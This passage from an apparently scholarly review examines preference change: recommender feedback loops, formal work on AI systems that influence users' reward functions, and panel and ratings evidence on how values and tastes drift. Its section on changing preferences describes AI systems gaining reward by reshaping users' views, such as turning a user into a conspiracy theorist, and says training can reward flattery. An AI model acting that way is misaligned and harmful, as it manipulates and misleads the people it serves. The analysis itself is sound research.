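With two items that have no features in common, say folk and jazz, the equations can be solved directly. If a is below 2, the user ends up liking both equally, even if they started out as a folk enthusiast. If a is above 2, equal liking becomes unstable. At a = 4, the user's preferences settle at 0.98 for one style and 0.02 for the other, and chance can help decide which. The paper reports more generally that algorithms that exploit more can polarise their users. Whether a is above or below 2, the system's estimate ends up matching the user's preferences.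 The system would record accurate predictions and little regret, although it helped create the tastes it predicts.

Other recent work treats this loop as a problem in control theory, the study of systems that respond to their own effects. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes several feedback loops between users, creators and recommenders that amplify biases, and argues that designers should plan for the whole loop. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) finds conditions under which, even with such planning, optimising the chosen objective doesn't guarantee stable opinions, and an optimal recommendation may not exist. In the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), where people accept recommendations at a fixed rate, the variety of what each person consumes shrinks over time with every recommender tested.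 These models derive the consequences of an assumed strength of influence, and don't measure how much recommendations change people's tastes in practice.

### Whose preferences should count

Policy regret allows for the system's influence, but it still needs ratings, and a person whose values have changed may rate the same outcome differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into a formal model. It contains

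- a set of states of the world, s;
- a set of states of mind, θ, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions, a, available to the AI system;
- the probability of each next pair (s, θ), given the current pair and the action;
- a reward function R for each θ, which gives the value of each action from that point of view.

A case is called normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

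In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values seeing the next at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views, under which doing nothing is worth 0. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory in each of T rounds, and each action is judged by his views at the time, the total reward is −100 + 100(T − 1). When T is greater than 2, this is more than the total of 0 from leaving him alone.

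Converting Bob adds little to the system's dynamic regret. The system loses 100 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because from then on it gives Bob exactly what he wants. Policy regret is worse here because it penalises a system that leaves Bob alone, giving it a regret of 100T − 200. Policy regret accounts for what would have happened had the system acted differently, but it doesn't specify whether to judge the result by Bob's original preferences or his changed ones.

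A system can also lower its dynamic regret by making people easier to serve. For two dishes over ten years, the formula √(SKT) gives about 540 for a person whose preferences switch 40 times and 85 for one whose preferences switch once. A system that made the first person's preferences as stable as the second's could cut its regret to about a sixth without serving better food. The algorithms in earlier sections don't plan to do this, because they treat preferences as outside their control. But a reinforcement learning system could discover it by trial and error, because its training reinforces whatever behaviour earns more reward over time. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of mind, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it allows a higher average reward.

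A system that plans less far ahead can still cause harmful changes in its users. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces users' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. They test these objectives on Bob's case and on Derek's, which is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He won't pursue it unless his assistant motivates him, and if he becomes a poet, he will hate being one.

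| Objective | Preferences that judge each action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at the time | Favours converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Favours converting Bob even over a single round |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock in old views; makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that path; still pushes Derek |
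| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, which must develop as they would without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Still chooses clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

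Under ParetoUD, their own proposal, a way of behaving is acceptable only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. The system then follows an acceptable one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all versions welcome, which might include good teaching, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical.

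Small examples like these show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change. That assumption makes the negative result stronger, because real preferences are harder to learn. The need for a "do nothing" action is a more serious difficulty, because it is unclear what doing nothing means for an assistant that someone has just asked for advice.

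Carroll and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, as used for assistants built on language models, resembles the final-reward objective. People compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have influenced their judgement, so training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward information. Documented cases of sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, fit this account. But the resemblance to the final-reward objective is loose, and the paper also lists this training method under myopic reward. Sycophancy alone does not show that anyone's values have changed, since flattery can win a good rating from someone whose preferences stay the same.

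## How people's values and attitudes change: evidence from panel studies

Measuring how much a system has changed someone's values requires knowing how much values change without it. The best evidence comes from panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, usually one to three years apart. These studies measure attitudes, such as opinions on abortion, and values, the broad goals that guide people's lives.

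### What each model predicts

Sociologists mostly compare two models. The settled-dispositions model gives person i a fixed baseline Uᵢ and treats the answer in survey wave t as

yᵢₜ = Uᵢ + εᵢₜ

where ε is a fluctuation that does not carry over to the next wave. It may be a passing mood, a misread question or an arbitrary choice by someone with no firm opinion. The active-updating model starts from the previous answer instead:

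yᵢₜ = yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + νᵢₜ

In the active updating model, ν is the effect of new experience, and it persists in every later answer. This model covers both gradual and abrupt change, since ν can be small every year, or zero for decades and then very large. The settled dispositions model is a fourth candidate, alongside the gradual, abrupt and adversarial models.

The main evidence is the correlation between people's answers in two waves of a panel study. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 if earlier answers don't help predict later ones.

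| Model | Correlation between two waves | One person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline with fluctuation | The same however far apart the waves are | Scatter around one level |
| Gradual drift | Falls as the gap grows | Move slowly away from where they started |
| Abrupt switches | Falls as the gap grows | Scatter around one level, then around another |
| Adversarial change | Anything | Anything |

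Correlations between waves cannot distinguish gradual drift from abrupt switches. If everyone moves 0.2 standard deviations between waves, up or down at random, the average squared change is 0.04. It is also 0.04 if one person in 100 jumps by two standard deviations and the rest stay where they are, so the correlations are the same in both cases.

Answers are partly random, so they can fluctuate even when the preference matrix stays the same. But if the fluctuation comes from real moods, each change of mood adds to both the total variation and the number of switches.

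### Are nearby answers more alike than distant ones?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested the two models on 183 questions from the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014 this survey interviewed three groups of American adults three times each, two years apart. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

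predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

The number β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second. If changes last, the second answer already reflects whatever was in the first, and φ approaches 1. If people fluctuate around a baseline, both answers are equally good evidence of that baseline, and φ is 1/2.

Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, there was no evidence of updating. One question with a fairly high φ, 0.62, asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of them gave the new answer again in the third. If every change had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated the new answer by chance. From the difference, Kiley and Vaisey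 conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed a lasting change.

That figure looks like half what it should be. If x people changed their answer for good, only the remaining 257 − x would split evenly in the third wave. Then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey also report that on most questions less than 1% of people made a lasting change, and on no question did more than 5%. If they calculated these figures in the same way, the limits should be nearer 2% and 10%, but lasting change within two years is still rare.

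Some of the exceptions involve habits that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church, belonging to a political party or owning a gun. Updating also varied with age on some questions. Among people over 30, the evidence of updating disappeared for trust in other people and for how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. But on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more than younger people.

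Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with models that had to fit all three waves instead of only predicting the last. They treated each panel separately, which gave 536 data sets, and penalised models for extra parameters. A settled-dispositions model did best in 71% of the data sets and an active-updating model in 16%, and the other 13% were inconclusive. Only three questions, on reading a newspaper, going to bars and owning a gun, showed updating in all three panels. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, because a gun bought one year is normally still in the house two years later.

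The 71% is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 176 questions included in all three panels, 58 were classified as settled in at least one panel and as updating in another. Real differences between the periods may explain some of this, but small samples are probably part of the reason. If everyone drifted at random by about 0.14 standard deviations a year, a typical person would move 0.45 standard deviations in ten years. But if the usual correlation between waves is around 0.6, waves four years apart would correlate only about 0.02 less than waves two years apart. The sampling error is also about 0.02 with some 750 respondents per panel, the number for the abortion question, so a four-year panel could easily miss this drift.

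Panel studies miss very fast change for a different reason. Kiley and Vaisey point out that if people made lasting changes between every pair of waves, their answers would look like settled dispositions with a lot of error. The coin-flip person, whose firm preference reverses at random in every round, would count as settled. So would someone who prefers tea every winter and lemonade every summer, if every interview took place in March.

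### Longer panels find more change

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from five countries that had followed people for between three and 36 years. He modelled each person's answers as a straight line, which can rise or fall, with temporary fluctuation around it. He found that people do change lastingly over their lives, but only a little compared with the stable differences between them, and that their answers also fluctuate substantially from year to year.

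The numbers seem to contradict Vaisey and Kiley. Of Lersch's 428 measures, the personal lines fitted best for 297 and settled dispositions for 112. The rest were inconclusive, and active updating won on none. Much of the conflict comes from counting questions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, object to this "tournament of models", because a question counts as changing whether its respondents moved a hair's breadth or reversed their views. They note that even in the 2020 study most questions showed some lasting change, and that Lersch's respondents moved by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. (An average that small could also arise if people moved much further in opposite directions.)

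Active updating's poor fit in the long panels is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. The plain version of the model carries every deviation forward, including those caused by bad moods and misread questions, so it fits badly wherever answers are noisy. A different and more believable model has a baseline that shifts a little each year, with temporary noise on top.

Edelmann and colleagues measured the amount of change instead, using 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. They split the variance of the answers into three parts: stable differences between people, change along each person's line, and residual fluctuation or error. Their measure is

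ω = change / (change + stable differences)

The median ω was 9.4%, and the highest was 26%. Questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and particular political leaders had some of the highest values, while those about religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties were close to the bottom. The residual typically made up 22% to 37% of the variance, several times as much as lasting change. On more than 80% of the American questions, lasting change made up a larger share for people without a college degree than for graduates.

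They conclude that change in adulthood explains little of why adults differ from one another. That is convincing, but individuals could still change considerably. If everyone in a long panel moved in a straight line by one full standard deviation of the stable differences, some up and some down, they would spend most of their time fairly near their own midpoints. The movement would therefore produce only a twelfth as much variance as the stable differences do. The measure ω would be 1/13, or about 8%, less than the median that Edelmann and colleagues found.

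Real movements were probably smaller than that. The analysis scores each line on the same answers it was fitted to, which counts some noise as change, and the same movement produces a larger ω when a panel has few waves. Even after allowing generously for both, the median is compatible with typical movements of half a standard deviation or more. For a system that serves one person over many years, the size of that person's movement matters more than its share of the variance in a population.

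### Schwartz's basic values

Values might be expected to change less than opinions on government spending, because psychologists have long assumed that values settle by early adulthood. Most research on how values change uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict.

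| Group | Basic values | What they emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought, novelty and excitement |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety, restraint and respect for custom |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success, and control over people and resources |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close by, and of everyone and of nature |

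The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Researchers usually score each value relative to a person's average rating, to measure how people rank conflicting goals.

Comparing people of different ages is not enough to show change. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) charted age differences among 80,814 people who took an online quiz matching them to Star Wars characters. Such differences can mislead, because they may arise from people changing as they age or from each generation growing up in different times. For example, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) found that hedonism mattered more to Dutch Millennials than to any older generation, yet its importance did not change in any generation over twelve years.

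Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 people through seven waves between 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between consecutive waves was 0.53, and it was hardly lower for waves three years apart than for waves one year apart. The correlation between the first and last waves was 0.44.

If all the movement between successive waves had been lasting change, as active updating describes, the correlation would have shrunk by about half with each of the six steps, to 0.02 after twelve years. If people had only fluctuated around fixed baselines, it would have stayed at 0.53. The actual correlation, 0.44, is far closer to the second prediction but slightly below it. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes the effect of fluctuation, if it was equally strong throughout, and leaves a correlation of about 0.83 between people's baselines at the start and at the end. That corresponds to a typical shift of about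 0.6 standard deviations in ten years. So most of the apparent change from one wave to the next is temporary, and a smaller part lasts and accumulates.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* One followed 242 highly educated peace activists from 1999, when they were about 28, to 2017. The other provided 26 years of data on 7,833 people from a representative survey, whose average age rose from 21 to 45. In both panels, roughly half of the variance in values was within persons. Personal trends explained only 3% to 6% of the variance among the activists and 5% to 10% in the representative survey. Most of the remaining within-person variance must be fluctuation and error, although the paper describes all of it as within-person change.

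The activists' individual trends varied around the average trend with a standard deviation of about 0.17 points per four years, or 0.77 points over the whole 18 years. When the study of their values began, the standard deviation between activists was 1.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the value. A person could therefore easily move by more than half of that initial standard deviation, even though trends explained so little of the variance.

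The pace and direction of change varied with age. In the representative survey, most change took place between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties, and ratings then levelled off towards the late forties. Among the activists, openness to change became less important during their thirties but returned to its original level by their mid-forties, so a study comparing only the first and last waves would have found no change.

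Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same panel that Leijen and colleagues had used. The fastest average change was in universalism, which rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over the eleven years of the study. Changes differed by age. Benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones, while stimulation and achievement became less important to younger adults and stayed stable among older ones. The results mostly agree with those of Leijen and colleagues, which shows that the findings hold under a different method, but the study is not an independent test because it draws on the same panel.

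Adolescents' values seem less settled than adults'. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) questioned 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18, measuring 19 more narrowly defined values. Over three years the correlations ranged from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obeying rules, compared with an average of about 0.53 for Dutch adults over the same interval. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaires, because narrower scales tend to be noisier. Even so, the students' compatible values tended to rise or fall together.

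### After wars, crises and the birth of a child

If values change mostly in response to events, a model with abrupt switches might describe people better than any average trend suggests. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combines 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, or simply at two points in time. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation. Across all events and values, g was 0.33. The table gives the statistically significant results.

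| Event | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of time alone | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | – | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Economic events in the region | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Deliberate attempts to change values | 0.51 | – | 0.50 | – |
| War and terrorism | – | 0.94 | – | – |

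The changes that came with time alone (first row) were larger than those that came with emigration. They were also larger than those that came with education, except in self-enhancement, where the two were almost equal. Education and emigration may therefore have added nothing to the effect of time. Only war, economic upheaval and deliberate interventions clearly exceed that effect for some values, and the two largest figures come from three and two samples respectively.

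It is also a problem that all the effects are positive, because openness and conservation are opposites in Schwartz's scheme and people can hardly come to put more weight on both. Pop and David did not predict a direction, and the pattern suggests that they pooled the sizes of changes regardless of direction. If so, even random variation between two surveys would produce a positive effect. The studies also differed so much that the overall figure of 0.33 has little meaning. The analysis supports the claim that the importance of values shifts measurably in many groups, most of all after war, but it cannot show that a typical life event changes the typical person.

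Some shocks change people's values only temporarily. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* reviews research in which Finnish adolescents gave more weight to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but soon returned to their earlier level. Young Israelis gave more weight to tradition, power and security during the 2006 war with Lebanon, and less to benevolence, universalism and self-direction. A model with a fixed baseline can accommodate a temporary shift, even one that affects a whole population at once.

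Other shifts in attitude last. Responses to all six of the General Social Survey's questions about gay rights showed active updating, during years when leaders of both American parties were coming to support same-sex marriage. Support for legalising marijuana rose over the same period, but the survey shows little lasting change within individuals, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute the rise mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. Similar trends in public opinion can thus come from different processes, and a system serving a single person could observe only the change within that person.

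The clearest break in the data came between 2008 and 2010, when the United States got a new president. For confidence in the executive branch, φ was 0.95 in the panel that began in 2008 and 0.57 in the panel that ran entirely under the new president. Respondents need not have changed their values, since the question now referred to a different president. A learning system would face the same ambiguity, because a person's choices can shift abruptly when an option changes, even if their values stay the same.

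Kiley and Vaisey's test can miss society-wide shifts altogether. If an event moves everyone's answer by the same amount, the intercept α absorbs the shift and φ does not change. The correlations in the long panels can also miss such a shift, because people keep their positions relative to each other.

### Where a conversion would hide

Individual conversions are much harder to find. If someone gave up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse, a panel with two-year gaps would record only that they preferred meat in one wave and avoided it in the next. Someone who lost the taste for it gradually over those two years would give the same two answers. Later waves would show whether the new preference lasted, but not whether the change had been sudden or gradual.

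Noise makes it even harder to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. In the Dutch panel, the fluctuation in a single measurement is about as large as the stable differences between people. By a rough calculation, someone measured seven times would have to jump by about three standard deviations before their record looked clearly different from a steady trend. Lersch's model adds to the difficulty because it fits a straight line to each person. When a person jumps halfway through a long panel, a straight line accounts for three quarters of the resulting variance, and the model treats the rest as fluctuation.

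Group averages hide individual jumps even when the jumps are common. Suppose that having a first child instantly makes family more important to people, and that first births are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 35. The group's average would climb smoothly for ten years although nobody changed gradually. This may have happened in the representative German survey, which measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy relationship. A series of individual jumps would produce the kind of smooth rise that Smallenbroek and colleagues found in that panel.

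The most suggestive evidence of large personal changes in the Dutch panel comes from how people ranked their values. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, so most people kept roughly the same order. But a quarter of the correlations were below 0.47, and the lowest was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. A few of these people may have had real conversions. Others may have answered carelessly in one of the two years, or cared about all nine values almost equally, so that small fluctuations shuffled the order. Because the comparison covers only two dates, it also can't show whether a reversal happened suddenly or gradually over the twelve years.

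A revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* accepts that people sometimes change substantially, but says that lasting change in adulthood is generally slow. That is a fair reading, though conversions do happen and no panel described here can measure how often. The 37 lasting changes in the abortion example give a rough rate for one question, about one or two people in a hundred every two years. Even there, a change from "no" to "yes" might be a reversal of deep conviction or a small step by someone who was undecided.

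### Which model the evidence favours

Different kinds of evidence favour different models, partly because they can detect different things.

| Evidence | Best-fitting model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes over four years | Fixed baseline with fluctuation | Slow drift too small for the samples to detect |
| Attitudes and values over ten years or more | Slowly moving baseline with fluctuation | Whether each person drifts or jumps |
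| Values from the mid-twenties to the mid-thirties | The same, with faster movement | Jumps at events such as parenthood |
| Terrorist attacks | Fixed baseline with a temporary departure | How many people's values never return |
| A new president, or the debate over gay rights | Lasting change in many people at about the same time | Whether the people changed or the thing they were judging |

Over a few years, the fixed baseline is a better first guess than any of the three models from online-learning theory. When someone changes their answer to a survey question, the change probably will not last. Over decades the fixed baseline becomes inaccurate, because small lasting changes add up to perhaps half a standard deviation or more in ten years. The evidence for gradual change is strong for whole populations but much weaker for individuals, since rare individual jumps at different times would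 produce nearly the same data.

The adversarial model is compatible with every row of the table, but it does not explain the regularities. If values could move in any way, there would be no reason to expect Dutch adults' values to correlate at 0.44 after twelve years, or change to slow down after the mid-thirties. Surveys a year or more apart cannot show whether people's preferences are stable, seasonal or chaotic from day to day, which is the timescale on which an assistant or recommender interacts with them.

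## How tastes change in ratings and consumption data

People rate, click on or buy films, music, news and goods many times a month, so records of this activity are much denser than survey data. They should show whether one person's taste drifts, jumps or fluctuates around a baseline. Researchers mostly study them by fitting one model in which tastes change and another in which they stay fixed, then comparing how well each predicts ratings that were not used to fit either model.

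### Koren's three-part model

The Netflix Prize was a public contest to predict film ratings, based on about 100 million ratings that 480,189 Netflix users gave between 1999 and 2006. The winning entry relied heavily on matrix factorisation. This method uses the ratings to learn a short list of numbers for each user's tastes and another for each film. It then predicts a rating by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In the method's plain form, a user's list does not change over time.

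Yehuda Koren's 2009 study of the Netflix ratings let the lists change. As Lo, Liao and Chang (2015) describe it in *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences*, each entry in a user's list is the sum of three parts:

taste(t) = fixed part + α · dev(t) + day-specific part

Here dev(t) is a fixed function of the date, and α is how fast this user's taste drifts. The day-specific term captures sudden departures from that drift. Koren also let how generously each user rates and how popular each film is vary over time, so that a month of high scores need not count as a change of taste.

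This is close to the slowly moving baseline with fluctuation that suits the long panel studies. Old ratings stay useful in such a model because they help estimate the fixed part, and Lo and colleagues also doubt that recent ratings always matter more. A lasting switch fits less easily, because the model would have to approximate it with the slow trend and a long run of daily corrections. The daily corrections can't predict much, since a system learns each one only from that day's ratings. They help fill in a missing rating from the same day, but not one from next week.

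### Half-lives of three years and thirteen

A later model drops the fixed part. In *Streaming Recommender Systems*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) assume that every entry in a user's list follows Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Over a time τ, the entry moves by a random amount with variance σ²τ. Films' lists move similarly, at their own rate. The researchers fitted the model to the first half of a set of 100,000 ratings by 706 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site run for research. They reported a half-life of 3.12 years for users' tastes and 13.06 years for films. They interpret the first figure to mean that a rating reliably reflects half of a person's taste for about three years.

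The half-life comes from a formula for how strongly today's list correlates with the list after a further time δ:

correlation² = u / (u + δσ²)

The model's uncertainty about an entry today is u. The expression falls to 1/2 when δσ² equals u, so the half-life is u/σ², the time future drift takes to add as much uncertainty as there is today. With a more precise estimate of a person's taste, that person's half-life would be shorter, even if their taste changed at the same pace.

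The published drift rates (the fitted σ²) are 0.0000117 for users and 0.000733 for films, about 63 times higher. The two scales may not be comparable, because the model can enlarge one set of lists and shrink the other without changing its predictions. For films to have the longer half-life despite their higher fitted drift rate, u has to be roughly 260 times as large for films as for users. That is plausible, since the full dataset contains about 140 ratings per user but only 12 per film. The thirteen-year half-life may therefore reflect how uncertain the model's estimates are for most films.

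The half-life summarises a decline in correlation that no one observed. The model produces such a decline whenever its drift rate is above zero, even if it has been fitted to people whose moods fluctuate around a fixed baseline.

Prediction is a better test. Chang and colleagues predicted the following week's ratings using only earlier ones. Song, Chang and Hu (2019), in *Coupled Variational Recurrent Collaborative Filtering*, later ran the same models and their own neural network on two of the same datasets. The table gives the reduction in prediction error compared with a plain static factorisation.

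| Model | MovieLens, Chang's test | MovieLens, Song's test | Netflix, Chang's test | Netflix, Song's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koren's | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Brownian motion | 9.7% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Song's neural network | – | 4.5% | – | 3.9% |

The gain from Brownian motion almost disappears in the second test, although Shiyu Chang worked on both papers. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues rebuilt the static model from all ratings to date at every step, which made it a stronger baseline. In each paper, the researchers' own model performed best. These models differ from the static one in more than drift, so their gains do not measure how much tastes change. Two other models that use dates did worse than the static one in Chang's test on MovieLens.

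### People who change smoothly and films that change in blocks

Song's network represents every user and film with a long-term part and a short-term part, and allows larger changes after longer gaps. When the researchers plotted the average lists of numbers representing users and films over time, the users' average moved smoothly, while the films' average stayed level, moved, and then stayed level again.

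Song and colleagues attribute the apparent contrast between gradual change in people and abrupt change in films to their model's update schedule. They updated the model every half year, and the films' long-term parts could change only then. This would produce half-year blocks even if popularity changed a little every day.

The smooth line for users is no better as evidence, because averaging over tens of thousands of people can hide individual jumps, as in the example of first births. The researchers also set the network's memory to fade over one week for users and four weeks for films, so their conclusion that users' preferences change more often than films' popularity partly follows from that choice.

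Average taste can also change abruptly when no individual's taste has changed. Chang and colleagues found a sharp shift in one dimension of users' average taste around 2001, and suggest a connection with the first *Lord of the Rings* film, released that year. New users who joined because of such films could have moved the average by themselves.

### Changing tastes or changing generosity

A person's ratings may rise because their tastes have changed or because they have become easier to please. In *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018) built a model in which either kind of change can be switched on or off. In the model, "bias" covers each user's generosity and each item's general popularity, while tastes cover how much a user cares about each feature of an item, such as genre, and which values of that feature they prefer, such as drama over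 comedy. Zafari and colleagues tested the model on data from two consumer-review sites, Ciao and Epinions, and from Flixster, a film site.

The researchers compared the new model with their own earlier static model, which it extends, so the comparison isolates the effect of change better than most. For users as a whole, every version with moving bias beat the static model in all 24 comparisons, which covered two error measures and three sites. Versions in which only tastes moved beat it in one of 18 comparisons.

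So most of the predictable change in these ratings is in how generously people rate and how popular items are. Taste may still drift too slowly to detect in such data, since Epinions has only about 17 ratings per user. Zafari and colleagues also scored each model at the point in training where its error was lowest, which understates the error of every model. But the difference between the two kinds of change is large and consistent. It affects what a system has to track, because a person who starts rating everything higher still makes the same choices between pairs of items.

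### Which people drift?

Lo and colleagues looked for drift in each user separately. They cut each dataset into ten slices by date, kept the last for testing, and merged the others into overlapping windows of five slices. For each window, they started from the user's static list and adjusted it to the ratings made in that window. They then fitted a linear rule to the user's changes from window to window and extrapolated it to the test period.

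On simulated users with built-in drift, this method cut prediction error by 7% to 27%. On real users it cut error by 5.04% for Ciao, 0.87% for Epinions, 0.78% for Flixster and 0.24% for MovieLens. For many users, the fitted rule kept their tastes the same. On Epinions, Flixster and MovieLens, most users' lists moved smoothly but without a consistent direction, which is roughly what fluctuation around a baseline would look like after smoothing. The smoothness is expected because neighbouring windows share four of their five slices.

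The 5% gain on Ciao was measured on 826 test ratings, and it may come from correcting the static model's errors on new users rather than from tracking changes in taste. According to Lo and colleagues, most of the gain came from users whose lists moved in a consistent direction, and they present one user as a clear example. The method leaves a user's list at its static value in any window without ratings. This user's list stays at that value for the first four windows and moves only in the fifth, so all of the user's earlier ratings must come from the last window before the test, which is too short a record to show a lasting change of taste. The adjusted predictions for this user are also all about 20% higher than the static ones, which is consistent with a new user who gives high ratings that the static model had underestimated.

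Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, sorted 99,355 Amazon reviewers of electronics and clothing into three groups by how much they drifted. The drift score combines how much a reviewer's mix of product categories changes from one active month to the next, how much their average rating varies, and what share of each month's items is new to them. The groups are the top quarter, middle half and bottom quarter of scores, so they would exist even if everyone drifted equally.

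Bae concludes that drift is pervasive, because the category measure averaged 0.795 on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap), and 92.2% of items were new. Both figures could be high without any change of taste. People rarely review the same product every month, so most items would be new anyway. A person with fixed interests who reviews one item a month, picked at random from five equally likely categories, would average 0.8 on the category measure, because consecutive months would match only one time in five.

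Bae's prediction results support the same conclusion. The system uses a language model to summarise each month, then models the direction in which the summaries change. Compared with SASRec, a standard model of purchase sequences, it improved the ranking of likely next purchases by 5% for high-drift users, 2% for the middle group and 49% for low-drift users. If the improvement came from following changes in taste, it should be largest for high-drift users. Removing the components that model change altered the overall score by less than 2%, and Bae acknowledges that no single component explains the improvement.

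### News and shopping over a few days

In *Contextual-Bandit Based Personalized Recommendation with Time-Varying User Interests*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2020) tested the switching model on a sample from the logs of 45.8 million visits to the Yahoo! front page over ten days in May 2009. For each news article, their algorithm estimates how the chance of a click depends on the reader's characteristics. It also keeps a window of the latest responses. If predictions from older data differ from the average response in the window by more than a set threshold, the algorithm treats this as a switch and restarts its estimates from the responses in the window.

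Detecting switches raised the click rate by 2.7% over the same method without detection, and by 1.3% in a version that also estimated a stable component shared by all articles. Xu and colleagues take this as verification that users' interests change. It does show that something changed, but the estimates are for articles and the readers differed from one visit to the next, so a story going out of date would produce the same gain. The researchers didn't compare their algorithm with one that assumes gradual drift, so the result isn't evidence for switches over a steady decline. They also tested the algorithm on listening records from Last.fm, a music service, and found gains of 2% and 2.4%, but they simulated the changes in that data.

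Giving each article its own estimates mattered far more than detecting change. The algorithm, which did both, had a click rate about 30% higher than one that detected changes but used the same estimates for every article.

In *ELBO_TDS*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a stable baseline in production data from a large online shopping platform. Features such as click rates fluctuated a good deal from day to day, but for most users and items the fluctuations stayed within bounds and did not add up significantly over time. They propose that, over a manageable period, stable preferences produce a core pattern and temporary influences cause variation around it.

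The bound is loose. For most items, the standard deviation of the three-day click rate was less than four times its mean. An item that attracted clicks in only one of 17 periods would have a ratio of exactly four, so a ratio just under four is compatible with very unstable appeal. The finding that fluctuations do not accumulate is more informative, but only for short periods. If values drift at random by half a standard deviation in ten years, as the panel studies suggest they might, they move by about 0.05 standard deviations in forty days, which is too little to notice in click data.

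Zhu and colleagues then trained a recommender to treat simulated short-term variation as noise. It predicted the next period's behaviour better than an ordinary model retrained on each new batch of data, and in a two-week live test it raised the value of sales per user by 2.33%. Following every fluctuation over a period of days therefore appears to be a mistake. A sales promotion during the test caused an abrupt shift. The ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, while the new one stayed steadier and recovered faster. Prices had changed that day, so the shift may not reflect a change in tastes.

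### Would the data have looked different under another model?

A model that assumes smooth change makes a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a system moves its estimate 5% of the way towards each new rating. If somebody loses all interest in horror films overnight, the estimate needs 14 ratings to cover half the distance to their new taste. For a person who rates two films a month, that is seven months of apparent drift. A switch detector makes the opposite error. If an article's click rate falls evenly from 6% to 4% and the threshold is half a percentage point, the detector may restart several times and record each restart as a switch. A lower threshold would lead it to record more.

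Most of the film studies score predictions by root-mean-square error, which depends on the average squared error. Like the correlations in panel studies, this measure can't distinguish small shifts in many people's tastes from large jumps in a few people's.

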